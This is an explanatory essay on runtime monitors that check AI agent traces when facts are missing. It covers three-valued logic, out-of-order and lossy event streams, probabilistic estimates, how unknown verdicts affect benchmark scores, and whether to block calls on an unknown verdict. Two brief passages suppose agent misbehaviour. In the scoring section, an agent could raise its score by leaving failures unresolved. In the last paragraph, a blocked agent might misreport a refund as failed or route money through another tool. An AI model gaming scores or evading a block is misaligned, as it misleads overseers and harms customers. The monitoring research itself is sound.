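A checker can handle an uncertain past by giving each doubtful fact the value "unknown" and extending the usual truth tables. These are the tables of the logician Stephen Kleene, with "?" for unknown:

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | if A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
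| true | ? | false | ? | true | ? |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |
| false | ? | true | false | ? | true |
| ? | true | ? | ? | true | true |
| ? | false | ? | false | ? | ? |
| ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

An unknown input matters only if it could change the result. For example, "false and unknown" is false, because no value of the unknown part could make it true.

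Take the email rule, ¬*e* W *r*, on a finished trace with a timed-out refund at step 1 and an email at step 2. Assume for now that the refund happened at step 1 or never. There are three ways to satisfy the rule:

1. A refund happens at step 1. This is unknown.
2. No email happens at step 1, and a refund happens at step 2. This is "true and false", which is false.
3. No email happens at either step. This is also "true and false", which is false.

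The rule is therefore "unknown or false or false", which is unknown. If the agent had retried successfully before sending the email, the refund at step 2 would make option 2 true, and "unknown or true" is true. The original request would still be in doubt, but that would no longer affect this rule.

Replacing a "?" with "true" or "false" never reverses a definite result, so a monitor built on these tables can report a true or false verdict as soon as it reaches one.

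### What the tables miss

Let *p* mean "the first request paid the customer". The statement "*p* or not *p*" is true in every compatible history. But *p* is unknown, so "not *p*" is unknown too, and the table for "or" returns unknown. The tables treat *p* and "not *p*" as unrelated, although one of them must be true.

The same weakness can hide a real violation. Suppose the shop requires a receipt if the refund went through and an apology if it didn't, and the agent sends neither. The agent has broken one of these requirements whatever happened to the refund. But the tables return unknown for each requirement, because each becomes "if unknown, then false", and so they return unknown for the two together. A checker that considered the two possible histories in turn would return false.

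A monitor that always found such answers would have to solve a much harder problem. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) gives the example of a rule that requires *p* at every step and also "not *p*" at some later step. No trace can satisfy this rule, so that monitor would have to return false before anything has happened. The paper's monitor returns unknown until it learns of a step at which *p* is false.

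An exact monitor must therefore be able to detect any rule that contradicts itself. One could test a rule for contradictions by running the monitor with almost nothing yet known about the trace and checking whether it returned false. Detecting contradictions is PSPACE-complete for LTL, and all known methods can take exponential time. For a richer logic with real-time deadlines, no algorithm can do it in every case. Evaluating an ordinary rule with the tables takes only polynomial time, although rules that compare data values, such as customer names or amounts, are harder.

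Bauer and colleagues' method does much of its computation in advance by translating the rule into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the rule. There is also no obvious way to adapt the method to messages that arrive out of order.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) shows that evaluating a formula part by part need not lose precision. It defines three-valued LTL this way, but assigns each part a family of sets rather than one of three values. An earlier claim that three-valued LTL can't be defined part by part applies only to the usual kind of LTL definition.

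A checker can often compute the exact answer for a finished agent trace by evaluating the rule on each compatible history and merging equivalent histories, as Knossos does. A sensible checker would start with the tables and consider separate histories only if the tables returned unknown.

### Gaps and messages that arrive late

Basin and colleagues designed their monitor for systems whose messages may arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all. A longer version, *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019), also covers rules about the past. The monitor keeps a timeline that begins as a single gap, and updates it in three ways:

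- A report of an event splits a gap in two and adds a known moment between them.
- A further report adds facts to a known moment.
- If the monitor learns that nothing happened during a gap, it deletes the gap.

It can learn this from message numbers. If a service numbers its messages, the monitor can tell whether one is missing.

Suppose each email needs an earlier refund, and both the mail server and the payment service send reports to the monitor. The mail server's message number 1 reports an email at second 50. The verdict for this email is unknown because a refund might have occurred in the gap before second 50. The payment service's message number 1 then arrives late and reports a refund at second 5, so the verdict becomes true. If that message had instead reported a refund at second 70, the monitor could have inferred from the message numbers that neither service had done anything before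 second 50. It would then delete the early gap and return false.

A simpler monitor could buffer all messages and sort them before checking, but this would delay reports of violations it could already detect. Basin and colleagues' prototype handles hundreds to thousands of events per second, depending on the rule, which is plenty for an agent that makes one call at a time.

Their method also records which missing facts leave a verdict open, which makes "unknown" much more useful to the person who has to investigate. In the example, the shop needs to find out what happened before second 50, and later refunds don't affect the verdict.

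The method requires accurate timestamps and messages. If the payment service reports a refund it never made, the monitor returns a definite but wrong verdict. The gap remains if the service sends no reports at all.

A gap also can't express partial knowledge. After a timeout, the shop knows that at most one extra refund from that request may still be pending, assuming no redelivery, but the monitor can only record that anything may have happened. If it leaves gaps between all the later steps to allow for a late refund, it must also allow for extra emails, so the verdict on "at most one email" becomes unknown even though only the refund is in doubt.

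### Missing amounts and damaged logs

Some rules depend on how much money moved. Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) handle these in *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* using TeSSLa, a language for calculating new streams of values from events. An event can have a known time but an imprecise value, such as a range of numbers. A gap represents every combination of events that could have happened during it.

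This suits partial batches. Suppose the shop has given out 300 dollars of store credit today when it loses the reply to its batch of five 40-dollar credits. The batch added between 0 and 200 dollars, so the total is between 300 and 500. The shop has certainly kept to a daily limit of 600 dollars, but if the limit is 400, the verdict is unknown. The total becomes exact again when the count restarts the next day, provided the batch is no longer running.

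Leucker and colleagues assume that the monitor has the range of each imprecise value and the start and end times of each gap. Without a limit on late commits, the shop doesn't know when the gap ends. Credits that take effect after midnight would belong to the next day's total.

They also found that operations that are exact on their own can lose accuracy when combined. If the batch has a 200-dollar budget and gave out between 0 and 200 dollars, then between 0 and 200 dollars remain. Adding the two ranges gives 0 to 400 dollars, although the true sum is always 200, just as "*p* or not *p*" can come out "unknown" although it is always true.

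A monitor that treats a damaged log as complete can miss violations or report false ones. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) presents a framework in which the user first describes how the log may be damaged, whether by lost events, events recorded in the wrong order, or corrupted data. The framework then builds a monitor that is provably optimal for that kind of damage.

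A monitor can recover from a temporary loss of events for some rules but not others. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) describes another group's algorithm for deciding whether a monitor can soundly check a given LTL rule after such a loss. The ticket rule can still become true if the monitor later detects the agent closing the ticket. "At most one refund" can still become false if the monitor detects two refunds, but it can't become true, even at the end of the run, because the lost events may include a refund.

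### Estimating the probability of a violation

A monitor can estimate how likely a violation is instead of leaving the verdict unknown. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes methods for programs that sometimes switch off their monitor because it slows them down. The basic method uses a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that the program moves between states the monitor can't see. Each state has its own probabilities of leading to other states and of producing particular events.

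1. The researchers train the model on complete traces.
2. While the monitor is on, each observed event updates the estimated probability of every state.
3. During a gap, the model's own probabilities predict how the state changes. A separate distribution describes how many events the monitor may have missed.
4. The method combines the possible states with the rule to calculate the probability of a violation.

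Bartocci and Grosu illustrate the problem with the rule "every *a* is eventually followed by a *c*". The complete trace is *a b b c a d b c*, and the monitor misses the second *a* and the *d*. The rule holds whatever the monitor missed, because any *a* in the gap comes before the final *c*, and Kleene's tables also return true. Bartocci and Grosu, however, say that nobody can be sure that the incomplete trace satisfies the rule. If the monitor had missed the final *c* instead, the verdict would be unknown and an estimate could help. It is worth checking whether the missing events affect the verdict before estimating them.

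The calculations often had more than ten times the overhead of monitoring the events themselves. Later versions computed results in advance or followed a random sample of possible states. Another improvement was a low-overhead check of part of the program's state at the end of a gap, which narrows the possibilities much as a read-back does after a timeout.

Ancona and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that receives a message every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting on its own, 90% of messages are routine pings, 5% are commands to go to maximum speed, 3% to stop and 2% to slow down. If one message goes missing, the rover is probably right to assume it was a ping. If two in a row go missing, the chance that both were pings is only 81%.

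Hidden Markov models can also represent false success replies, because a state can produce a misleading observation. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 refund requests result in no payment, and the service replies "success" to two of those 20 and to all 980 requests that are paid. About 0.2% of its success replies are then false. The model can include that small doubt in each verdict without always returning "unknown".

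A shop would struggle to find such numbers. Bartocci and Grosu train on complete traces, but even an agent trace with no gaps doesn't record what the service did. The shop would have to check many past refunds against the payment service's records, and the results might not apply during an outage, when timeouts are most common. A probability can't show whether a particular customer received the money, so it is more useful for deciding which open cases to investigate first.

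The methods cover different kinds of uncertainty:

| Method | Whether an effect happened | When it happened | Whether a success reply is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-valued LTL | No | No | No |
| Basin and colleagues | Yes | Yes, using gaps | No |
| Leucker and colleagues | Yes | Within a gap whose limits are known | Only if the user marks the reply as imprecise |
| Lossy event streams | Yes | If the user allows for reordering | If the user allows for this kind of corruption |
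| Hidden Markov models | As a probability | As a probability, if the states record the order | As a probability |

### Counting unknown verdicts in a score

A benchmark has to combine the verdicts on many runs. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) reports verdicts for agents working on permissions, refunds and requests that needed clarification. Of 32 attempted runs, 30 finished, of which 23 passed, 2 failed and 5 remained unknown.

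Let *n*₊, *n*₋ and *n*? be the numbers of passes, failures and unknowns, and *N* their total. Counting every unknown as a failure and then as a pass gives the range

[*n*₊ / *N*, (*n*₊ + *n*?) / *N*] = [23/30, 28/30],

or 76.7% to 93.3%. Leaving out the unknowns gives 23/25, or 92%, which is near the top of that range. Gao recommends reporting this figure together with the share of runs that have a definite verdict, here 25 of 30.

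The result also depends on whether the denominator includes the two unfinished runs. Both ended in an error when an agent reused a key with different parameters, and Gao counts them separately. Including them as further unknowns would widen the range to 71.9–93.8%.

Gao warns that the range bounds the true success rate only if every run has a definite yes-or-no outcome, even an unknown one, and every recorded pass or failure is correct. The 30 runs don't meet the first condition. In the five unknown cases, the agent asked for clarification and got no trusted answer. The correct document depended on that answer, so there is no hidden fact about whether the agent succeeded. The range of 76.7% to 93.3% therefore describes how the labels could be counted, not what the success rate could be.

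A second study did meet this condition. Gao hid the evidence for 96 of 192 runs in which agents handled product returns in a shopping benchmark. The remaining evidence established 92 successes, so the success rate could be anywhere from 47.9% to 97.9%. An independent check with all the evidence had found 187 successes, or 97.4%, so the range was correct but very wide.

In another test, Gao withheld required facts from copies of all 192 runs. The basic checker marked every copy as a failure, although the agents' behaviour hadn't changed. A version that checked whether the evidence was complete marked every copy as unknown.

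"Exactly one refund" meets the first condition, because the payment service either made exactly one refund or it didn't. False success replies can violate the second condition. Suppose a checker examines 100 refund runs and finds 70 passes, 10 failures and 20 unknowns, so it reports a success rate between 70% and 90%. If two of the passes rest on false success replies and all the unknown runs failed, the true rate is 68%, below that range.

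Leaving out the unknown runs would give a success rate of 87.5% here. That estimate is fair only if unknown runs succeed about as often as the others. This is unlikely after timeouts, because agents in LIMBO often caused duplicates when requests committed late. If 15 of the 20 unknown runs had failed, the success rate would be 75%. When unknown cases are dropped, an agent can also score higher by leaving its failures unresolved, for instance by never checking whether a timed-out refund went through.

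Unlike a confidence interval, the range doesn't narrow as researchers add runs. If a fifth of runs are always unknown, it stays 20 percentage points wide, and only better evidence can narrow it. The range may also be wider than necessary if the unknown outcomes depend on each other. For example, if exactly one of two unresolved runs must have succeeded, the pair contributes one success, but the range allows for zero or two.

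### Blocking or proceeding on "unknown"

Some monitors can stop a call before it runs, and the people who deploy them have to decide what happens when the verdict is unknown. Blocking every call with an inconclusive verdict isn't workable under three-valued LTL, because the mere possibility of a later violation can make a verdict inconclusive. For example, the verdict on "at most one refund" is inconclusive from the start of the run because the agent might issue two refunds later, so the monitor would block every call, including a legitimate first refund.

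Uncertainty about an earlier call is a reason to block a new one only if it means the new call could break a rule. After a refund request times out, a second refund might pay the customer twice, but looking up the order can't. The monitor can block the second refund and let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on whether the first went through.

Both choices have costs, since blocking the retry may leave the customer unpaid and allowing it may pay the customer twice. Let *q* be the probability that the original request takes effect at some point, *D* the cost of a duplicate and *B* the cost of a wrongly blocked retry. Blocking has the lower expected cost if

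*q* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *B*, which means *q* > *B* / (*B* + *D*).

If a duplicate refund costs the shop 40 dollars and a delayed one costs 5 in customer service, the shop should block the retry when *q* is above about 11%. If a duplicate fraud warning email might cost 1 dollar in annoyance and a missing one 20, the shop should allow the retry unless *q* is above about 95%. A single threshold for all of an agent's tools would be wrong for at least one of these calls.

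van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, use a similar threshold. Their monitors treat a series of observations as unsafe when the probability of an unsafe state is too high. But a shop rarely knows *q*. Without it, blocking is the better default for refunds, because the shop can still pay a delayed refund later, while it may never recover a duplicate. This argument doesn't apply to a warning that is useless if it arrives late.

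If the monitor only blocks the retry, the customer may never get the money. Ferrando and Malvone propose a "rational" monitor that can change what it observes when information is missing. For the refund, it could hold the retry, send the payment service an attempt query, and allow the retry only if the original request had ended without effect. If the request is still pending, the monitor has to keep waiting or hand the case to a person.

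When the monitor blocks the call, its message to the agent should state that the outcome of the original request is unknown and that someone is checking it. If the message is only "refund blocked", the agent could tell the customer that the refund failed, or send the money through another tool.
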